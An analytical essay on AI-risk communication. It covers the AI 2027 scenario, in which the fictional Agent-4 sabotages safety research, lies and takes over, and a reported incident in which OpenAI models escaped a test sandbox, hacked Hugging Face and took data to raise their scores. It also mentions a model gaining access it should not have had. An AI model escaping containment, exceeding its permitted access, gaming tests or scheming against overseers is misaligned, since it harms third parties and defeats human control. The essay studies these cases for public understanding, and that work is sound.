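A time horizon is much easier to understand than a score on a technical test, because everyone knows what an hour of work is. It is also easy to misread. An "eight-hour time horizon" means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, though the model itself may take minutes. Readers may think it means that the model can work for eight hours without help, or that it can be trusted with a day's work. For a job where a mistake would be serious, the horizon at 80% success, which METR also reports and which is considerably shorter, is a better guide. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way of checking the result, while much of an employee's day has neither.

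Alexander uses time horizons more carefully. He thinks their trend points to human-level performance near the early end of his own range of dates, but he also considers abilities that are harder to measure, such as situational awareness, and those he can judge only by how fast they seem to him to be improving.

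## Scenarios and stories about the future

Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe still doesn't know what would happen, in what order, or who could stop it. Harford objects that even a correct P(doom) would not show a government which precaution to take, and the same is true of any probability given without a story. A written scenario describes causes, a sequence of events, and people who must make decisions before they know the outcome. These details let a reader reject one step and keep the rest, which isn't possible with a bare probability. They can also make a scenario more believable than it deserves to be.

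### How AI 2027 works

The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on its website in April 2025. Kokotajlo, the project's leader, had predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports in a 2021 blog post, more than a year before ChatGPT. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND, Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote their drafts and, according to the project's *About Us* page, was responsible for "the fun parts of the text".

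AI 2027 is told in the present tense, starting in mid-2025 and moving a few months at a time until the end of 2026, then month by month through 2027. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. In early 2026, its AI speeds up research on better training methods by 50%. By June 2027 the research is ten times as fast as it would be with people alone, and by September about fifty times. Chinese spies steal one of the models in February 2027, so neither side feels able to slow down. The September model, Agent-4, has developed its own goals during training and quietly sabotages some of the research that might expose it. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times.

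A committee of company executives and government officials then decides whether to keep using Agent-4, and the reader chooses between two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a treaty that serves neither country, and in mid-2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, question them separately, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then train a weaker model that reasons in readable English and develop more capable ones from there. Humans stay in charge, but control rests mostly with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

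The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending one period at a time, without planning the outcome in advance, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on some 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from much the same situation, and found it harder to write. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending in which humanity gets much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't come up with politics that seemed realistic. He agreed that even the slowdown ending depends on more luck than one should expect.

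The AI Futures Project's *Research* describes five background papers that support the story, covering computing power, the date of the first superhuman programmer, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed these papers, which he thinks turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. He is only partly right about their role. Lifland told AXRP that the team put the computing figures straight into the text and chose Agent-4's goals from a list of hypotheses in the paper on goals. But the papers on dates and speed came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes.

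### What readers made of it

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* only that Vance "claims to have read it". Lifland said the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He was pleased that many people now took the possibility of fast progress more seriously, but thought the title had led readers to focus on one year.

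The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, or single most likely year, and all of them had later medians. For example, someone might give superhuman AI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. 2027 is then the most likely year, but there is an 82% chance that it will arrive later, and the median is 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers at launch to think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster. On the scenario's own site, this information was in a footnote (the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* says the story depicts "something like our mode"). In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", which suggests that the footnote had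 not been enough.

Newspaper readers had even less information. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes the work as a "forecast" in its headline but as "a detailed fictional scenario" in its text. Lifland recalled that journalists also attributed the numbers from the project's model to Kokotajlo, although a label next to the graphs identified them as Lifland's.

Much of the criticism was about the dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, found fault with the model behind the 2027 date. In one of the model's curves, the length of task that AI can handle rose to infinity within a few years, almost regardless of the starting length. Lifland accepted some of titotal's points and the team revised the model, but he rejected the broader argument that such exercises have little value. The team also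 replaced a graph on the site because they had generated its curve wrongly.

Other critics questioned the plot. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asked why the people in the race ending are so defenceless. The story has cures for most diseases by 2029, and he argued that a world with such medicine would also be much better at stopping an engineered plague. He could make this objection only because the scenario specified a weapon and a date. Lifland had hoped for more engagement of this kind. The project offered $2,500 for a good rival scenario, but the entries "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped".

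*Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses *AI 2027* as its main example of a story taking the place of evidence. Events that follow naturally in a story need not follow in reality, and a writer can always produce an equally smooth story with a different ending, as *AI 2027* does with its two endings. The criticism is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, which has five background papers, but many readers never opened them, and for those readers the story did take the place of evidence.

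### A slower future in a different form

In the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes a future where AI changes the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the time people and institutions take to reorganise around those products. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because the gains came only when they redesigned the factory layout and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delays for AI, above all in work where errors are dangerous. They expect many jobs to become supervising AI, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to stop a superintelligence that they doubt will appear in the form others fear.

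*AI as Normal Technology* has no characters or plot and hardly any dates, which makes it harder to remember and harder to prove wrong. Lifland argued that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to argue with. If Chinese spies have not stolen a leading model by March 2027, readers will know that *AI 2027* was wrong about that. It is hard to think of an event next spring that would show *AI as Normal Technology* to be wrong.

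A reader who weighs the two is therefore comparing a story with an argument. Marcus compared parts of *AI 2027* to a thriller, and the next two groups of experiments give some reason to think that this form helps it. The two projects also disagree less than they seem to. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, people from both agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes far more general and capable, and that AI that advanced would not be normal if it came soon.

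### Why detail persuades

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as a whole, for the same reason that a seven-step case for doom is weakened by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the one before it happened, the chance of the first three all happening is about 51%. The chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though each step is likely.

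Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people can judge a longer story to be more probable than a part of it. In their most famous problem, they described a woman called Linda, who had been politically active as a student, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

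Some critics think that people in the Linda experiment took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Another experiment avoids this problem and is closer to AI forecasting. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and gave an average answer of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, and gave an average answer of 0.47%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension that they may not have thought of otherwise.

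A good scenario consists largely of such reasons. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* explains why Congress gets angry, and the stolen model explains why the committee is afraid to pause. Lifland acknowledged that the individual details are unlikely, and said the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they wrote for their AI, because any exact goal is improbable. He also said he thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone if it took over, although several of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Readers will probably remember those deaths more than anything else in the race ending.

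Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't solve the problem, as Lifland also pointed out. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the more likely option will describe two years in which nothing extraordinary happens. The chance of that is 0.97²⁴, or 48%, so at least one extraordinary event is slightly more likely than not. Lifland thought that the team should perhaps have included more surprises, but each one would have given critics something else to call absurd. The AI Futures Project made at least one decision with readers' scepticism in mind. In a text box in the race ending, it explains that it left out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, partly because such claims "naturally engender skepticism", and gave the AI the skills of an extremely good lobbyist instead. Making a scenario more believable does not necessarily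 make it more probable.

The arithmetic can also mislead sceptics. If a ten-step story has an 11% chance of coming true, its ending may be more likely than that, because other stories could lead to it. Five mutually exclusive routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, would together give it a 25% chance. Someone who finds the bioweapon in *AI 2027* far-fetched has reason to doubt that route to losing control of AI, but not to dismiss the others.

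### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, without giving either group any new information about the race. In results he published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did.

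Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. The symptoms were either easy to picture, such as muscle aches and bad headaches, or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Some students only read the description, while others had to imagine catching the disease. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to fall ill, but those who struggled to imagine the hard ones rated their risk lower than students who had only read about them.

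This may explain two opposite claims about *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario makes the danger feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does. Trippenbach and colleagues assert that the public has so little feel for exponential growth that the scenario "feels" unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. Neither side reports testing its claim. If Sherman's result carries over, both could be right about different parts of the scenario. Most people can picture a spy copying a file or a committee splitting 6–4. They may find it much harder to picture an AI that does a year's research in a week or covers the prairies with solar panels, and trying to could leave them more doubtful. This is a guess based on a small experiment about disease symptoms, and it would be easy to check by asking readers of *AI 2027* to rate each chapter.

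Detailed scenarios can lead even experts to overestimate probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to work through detailed scenarios for those countries, such as how Quebec might or might not leave Canada. As they broke the possibilities into more specific stories, they found something plausible in each and raised their estimates until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas usually forecast better than those with a single big theory, but in this exercise they inflated their estimates more, seemingly because they were more willing to see how each story might come true.

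### Fiction and film

*The Day After* is the best-studied case of a story about a possible catastrophe that reached a national audience. About 100 million people watched the television film on 20 November 1983. Several research teams questioned people before and after the broadcast, including the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak and the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman. Broadly, they found that viewers thought and worried more about nuclear war, but their opinions on arms policy changed little. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that raised the salience of an issue and mobilised the public. The before-and-after studies support the claim about salience better than the claim about mobilisation.

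Even the modest effects are hard to attribute to the film. People chose whether to watch, and newspapers in the surrounding weeks were full of arguments about it, so those who missed it got some of the message anyway. The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Reagan, who watched it about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Vance's reading of *AI 2027* could matter in the same way, but in neither case can anyone separate the story's effect from that of everything else the politician was hearing.

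AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, but it has been the subject of films for decades. Trippenbach and colleagues think that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but also make it look like a problem for superheroes. The takeover in *AI 2027* is very different from the one in *Terminator* because almost nothing looks wrong for more than two years. The AI gives good advice, the economy booms, and people who warned of disaster are mocked. Someone waiting for killer robots would see no cause for concern even when, according to the story, it is already too late. The story's officials underestimate superintelligence partly because it "sounds like science fiction".

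Researchers on AI and society tend to dislike both frightening and cheerful stories about AI. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and sociology in the summer of 2020. The interviewees described positive stories as either too optimistic or close to magic, and negative ones as either spectacular tales of superintelligence or stories about threats to jobs and safety. All of them thought this polarisation was unhelpful, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies, who profit from attention. They saw a lack of stories about ordinary uses, such as cooking, gardening or care for the elderly, and about what people might want from AI.

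These are the opinions of people who study AI narratives, as Chubb and colleagues acknowledge, and the interviews did not measure how stories affect audiences. They also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Since then, many people have become familiar with ordinary uses of AI without needing stories about them. The complaint that superintelligence stories distract from real AI is also weaker now that several leading companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

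### Did Wall Street mistake a story for a forecast?

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Alap Shah and the small firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment stands at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1%. The essay was presented as a "scenario, not a prediction", according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, but investors may have taken it for a forecast.

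It is unclear whether the essay caused the fall. *Global intelligence crisis takes the market down* (DePorre, 2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". City AM also pointed to uncertainty over trade and to pressure on technology shares from new AI tools. Share indexes move by 1% fairly often, so one day's movement can't show how much of the drop was due to the essay.

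Even if the essay was the main cause of the fall in prices, the sellers may have understood that it was a scenario. Suppose an investor thought there was a 2% chance of a crash like the one in the memo, and reading it raised her estimate to 5%. Three extra percentage points of a 38% loss reduce the expected value of her shares by a little over 1%, so she might reasonably pay about 1% less for them. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to sell. Some may have raised their estimates too far because the memo was vivid, as the imagination experiments would suggest, but the fall in prices cannot show that they did.

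The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the Citrini sell-off to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says sent thousands of Americans into a panic. That account is doubtful, since media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, and a ratings survey that night found only about 2% of households listening. Both cases show how tempting it is to believe that other people can't tell fiction from news. The sell-off is decent evidence that a scenario can quickly get investors' attention, but weak evidence that they confuse scenarios with forecasts. The reception of *AI 2027*, including the notes added to it and its co-author's complaints, is better evidence of confusion, though it is also anecdotal.

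### Remedies

The most common remedy is to write several branches. Lifland said that one reason for the second ending was the worry that a single one would make the team seem more confident than it was. Explaining how an outcome could come about makes people think it more likely, and in the 1990s the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that having people explain a plausible alternative as well reduced this bias. However, Tetlock's experts worked through many branches and overestimated the likelihood of most of them. These results are compatible because a second story can reduce the bias toward the first, while judging each story separately can still make all of them seem too likely.

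Branches also give readers more ways to mistake an author's purpose. The AI Futures Project has since published a variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two close competitors, and a follow-up called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of the follow-up, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The race ending is a prediction, and *Plan A* is what the authors want to happen. The slowdown ending is neither, because they endorse the decision to slow down but are alarmed by many of the later choices. They explain this in the text, but few people who hear about the scenarios second-hand will know it.

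Giving each branch a probability addresses the inflation that Tetlock found, provided that the probabilities must add up to 100% and one branch covers everything the authors didn't think of. An expert who gives 30% to each of five mutually exclusive futures can then see the mistake, because the total is 150%. No experiment seems to have compared how readers respond to an AI scenario with and without a probability attached. Tversky and Kahneman's paper does support a related remedy, asking about numbers of cases instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only about 25% did. An author could similarly write that, out of 100 futures starting from today, perhaps 20 move as fast as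 the story and perhaps 5 of those end the same way.

Signposts are events that would show which scenario the world is following. *AI 2027* makes many checkable predictions, from scores on named tests to a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. Its authors' own *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed, which is impressive for a document that many people called science fiction. But a signpost helps only if the rival scenarios disagree about it. Better chatbots and bigger data centers were likely on almost anyone's view, including Narayanan and Kapoor's. How much AI speeds up AI research is a far more useful signpost, because the race to superintelligence in *AI 2027* depends on that speedup and a slower future does not. *AI 2027* also describes its predictions after 2026 as much less grounded, so its good record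 so far is weaker evidence about the takeover than it may seem.

Role-playing lets people take part in a scenario instead of reading about it. The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people that begins in April 2027, just after China has stolen the model. Players have included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a world war. People who play twice can see the same starting point lead to different endings, in a way that even a story with two endings cannot convey. The project says that many participants found the exercise helpful, but it has not published a before-and-after study of their beliefs, and the participants are not typical members of the public.

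Role-playing has done well as a forecasting method in other settings. Kesten Green had students play the parties in real but unfamiliar conflicts, such as industrial disputes, and compared their decisions with what had happened. The students' decisions matched the real ones in more than 60% of cases, while game theorists who predicted the outcomes without role-playing were right about a third of the time. The parties to those conflicts were people with ordinary motives, which students can imitate. In an exercise about advanced AI, someone has to play the superintelligence, and nobody knows whether the portrayal is accurate.

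## Arguments, examples and present-day harms

Most people will hear about the danger of AI in a few sentences, rather than by reading a scenario as long as *AI 2027* or spending four hours acting one out. They may hear a single argument, an account of something an AI system did, or the story of a person it hurt. Researchers and campaigners have tested which of these make an unfamiliar risk believable. Most of the tests are small. Some measure how probable people think the risk is, some measure how concerned they are, and some measure what would make them sign a petition.

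### Single arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, tested eleven short arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest of four rounds. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One of the eleven was a control. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

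The arguments had little effect. In the largest round, 65% of people gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

The ratings were even harder to interpret. Every argument scored between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music had the third-highest rating, although it ranked third from the bottom at raising probability estimates. Perhaps some people were only agreeing that AI will be good at making music. It is harder to explain why one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People can evidently call a message compelling without believing its conclusion any more than before.

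The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of the risk, although people who warn about AI often use it. This is probably because the text suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, which gives someone who starts at 24% good reason to lower their estimate. The argument may still have left people better informed about what researchers think.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, dangerous tools and change that comes too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival to humanity, such as a second intelligent species, came next. The 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, or about 45 each, so a few large changes of mind could reorder this ranking.

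The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a figure, some moved a slider and some pressed a button showing a range. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, possibly because options such as "under 1%" made a very low answer look normal. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps partly because it is hard to stop a slider at the same place twice.

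In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Communicators who want higher estimates therefore have a reason to leave out the objections, even though including them would help people understand the dispute.

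Hearing objections doesn't always lower people's estimates of the risk. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes putting counterarguments and common questions to him. The audience's average estimate rose by 6 points, and by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Soares could answer each objection, while readers in the AI Impacts test saw a list with no replies. The comparison is weak, though, because the Harvard audience chose to attend, started at an average of about 50%, and answered a survey that Soares had helped to write.

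People also report changing their minds more often than they change their probability estimates. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. One summarised experts' concerns, one explained how AI systems take their goals literally, one compared superintelligence with something familiar, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had increased their concern about catastrophic risks. In AI Impacts' main round, only 20% raised their probability estimates. The two studies used different texts and questions, however, and some of Wilson's readers may have wanted to please him, since 20 of them were friends and relatives. He also had no comparison group. The story had the highest average effect, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

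### One victim or many

Another team tested examples instead of arguments. They wrote short texts about several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, they wrote one version about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. They gave one text to each of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose whichever text people read, but it rose significantly more after a story about one person. Readers also rated those stories as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

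The most effective text was about a person killed or injured by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It described a hypothetical future event, while the other individual stories came from news reports. A story about a harm may therefore work even if the harm hasn't happened, which is encouraging for people who want to explain existential risk and can't point to any victims. But an invented victim can also raise at least as much concern as a real one, so writers should tell readers when a story is invented.

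These results need some caution because the research behind them has replicated poorly. Psychologists have long believed that people give more to one named child than to many anonymous ones, which they call the "identifiable victim effect". Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published a well-known demonstration in 2007. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to reproduce it, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. In a repeat of a different classic experiment, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of a $5 payment they would donate. Neither the number of children nor the names and photographs affected the amount. An earlier analysis that combined 41 results found only a very weak effect, and the largest studies in it found almost none.

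The two sets of findings can both be right. The charity experiments mostly added a name and a face to the same short appeal, while the AI experiment compared a text about what happened to somebody with one that gave figures. The more likely lesson is that people respond to a vivid account of how a harm comes about, and that adding a name to a statistic does little. The AI study also measured concern about a risk, while the charity experiments measured how much people would give.

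A story about one victim can show how a harm happens, but it gives almost no information about how often. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million and has 500 million users. A newspaper could then publish a true story about a different one of the 500 victims every week for more than nine years. Its readers would reasonably believe that the harm was common, even though it would be very unlikely to happen to any one user. One sentence giving the rate would correct this impression, but the experiment suggests that it will move readers less than the story does.

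### An example that had already happened

Engagious, an American research firm, found partly by accident how powerful a real example can be. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups that the firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like. The script argued for safety rules on AI. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposed policies.

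In the July round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of what had happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Participants had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture in July, but in August they found it plausible.

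The incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The models ran in a sandbox where they could reach one internal service for downloading approved programs. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get to the open internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. They broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores, though the immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

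This incident, in which AI models escaped from a test and attacked a real company, is an unusually good example of why researchers worry about control. The models were trying to score well, not acting out of hatred, and they did so in a way their makers had not intended and did not stop for some time. A listener who has heard about it no longer has to imagine such an attack.

But the incident supports some claims much better than others. OpenAI had set the models a hacking task, so only their choice of target was surprising. No one has reported that they tried to take power or resist a shutdown. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one connected to a download service was never truly sealed. She saw the event largely as an ordinary security failure of a kind that a nuclear plant would not tolerate. Marius Hobbhahn,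 who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, instead asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain these. Both could be right. Several experts said they couldn't judge how severe the incident was because OpenAI had not yet published details such as the models' instructions.

Word choice also affects how people picture an incident. The headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) describes an event that Altman himself called a "significant security incident". People would probably picture a malicious AI if they knew only the headline, or a stolen password if they knew only Altman's statement.

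An example like this can justify a large change of mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies will have serious trouble controlling their models, and that an escape like this one is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The example should then raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to about 31%. The horror in the August groups was therefore not obviously an overreaction. The listener's estimate of the chance of extinction should rise by fewer percentage points, because extinction also requires more capable systems, an irreversible failure and other conditions.

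One case also gives little indication of how often such incidents happen. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its model Mythos gained access it should not have had, which a researcher discovered on receiving an email from the model while eating lunch in a park. To help listeners judge how serious the problem is, a speaker should mention that there have been several such cases and that none is known to have caused a disaster.

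The Engagious tests are weak evidence about how much the example itself achieved. The focus groups were small, the summary gives no participant numbers, and no comparison group heard the old script in August. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. That admission could have made sceptics more receptive on its own, and Engagious thinks it may explain why people started talking about *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. A firm looking for a persuasive script is also likely to notice persuasion more readily than misunderstanding. Still, the result fits the study of individual victims, which found that an account of an event has more effect than an assertion that the event is possible.

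### Putting jobs and children first

The Engagious script discussed jobs and children before catastrophe, on the assumption that audiences would listen more readily if it began with problems they already recognised. The most detailed evidence for this assumption comes from the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, a campaign agency. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

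They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message three or four times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. In the simplest form of scoring, a message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times out of 3,500 scores (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or +0.2. A score of zero means that people picked it as best and worst equally often. Asking people to choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which many respondents call everything important.

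The jobs theme had the highest average score. Children came next, and all three messages on that theme did well, whatever their wording. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups of respondents, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". They think one reason is how people react to reminders of death, but they did not test this.

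When Americans in the October 2025 survey had to choose, they said that messages about jobs and children would do more to make them act. The survey cannot show whether anybody would act, and Seismic's own focus groups give a reason for doubt, since people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also did not test whether respondents understood or believed the messages, or whether the messages were true, so a false message about children could have come first. AI Impacts' result is a further warning, because people there rated an irrelevant argument about music above most of the arguments about danger.

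A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the messages are. A jobs message might lead 6 people in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message 5. If nearly everyone slightly preferred the jobs message, it would win nearly every time the two appeared together, making a difference of one signature in a hundred look much larger than it is. The extinction messages might also have persuaded many people who saw nothing else.

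Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. A better message about existential risk might have raised that theme's average too, although it would have needed a large improvement to do well.

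Concerns rank differently when people are asked about them in other ways. For *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked people to rate 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top. More than half were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. This seems at odds with the idea that people care about a risk only if it affects their own lives. It is compatible with the MaxDiff result, though, since people may worry most about propaganda and still be more likely to write to a politician about their children's school.

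Approaching AI through other issues assumes that the public ranks AI itself low, which is also changing. In surveys by the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), AI still ranked only 29th out of 39 issues, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The MaxDiff survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident, and nobody seems to have published a repeat since.

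Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. After a chatbot has contributed to a suicide, for example, a government might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Each of these rules could also help catch a model that is trying to escape human control. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

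They acknowledge that this may not happen. A campaign about chatbots and children could end with age limits on chatbots, which would satisfy the public and do nothing about a laboratory's most advanced system. It could also provoke companies into portraying all concern about AI as a moral panic. They call public pressure over everyday harms necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence that it is insufficient is stronger than their evidence that it is necessary, because governments sometimes act on dangers that few voters think about.

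### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Campaigners like Trippenbach see present-day harms as a way to bring people round to larger risks. Many critics worry instead that talk of larger risks draws attention away from present-day harms. The argument became heated in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions whether the signatories meant it. It argues that if they believed current systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centers at once. *No need to wait for the future*, by researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute, makes the more general complaint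 that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" is a disservice to people whom AI is affecting today. It also points to the energy and water that data centers consume.

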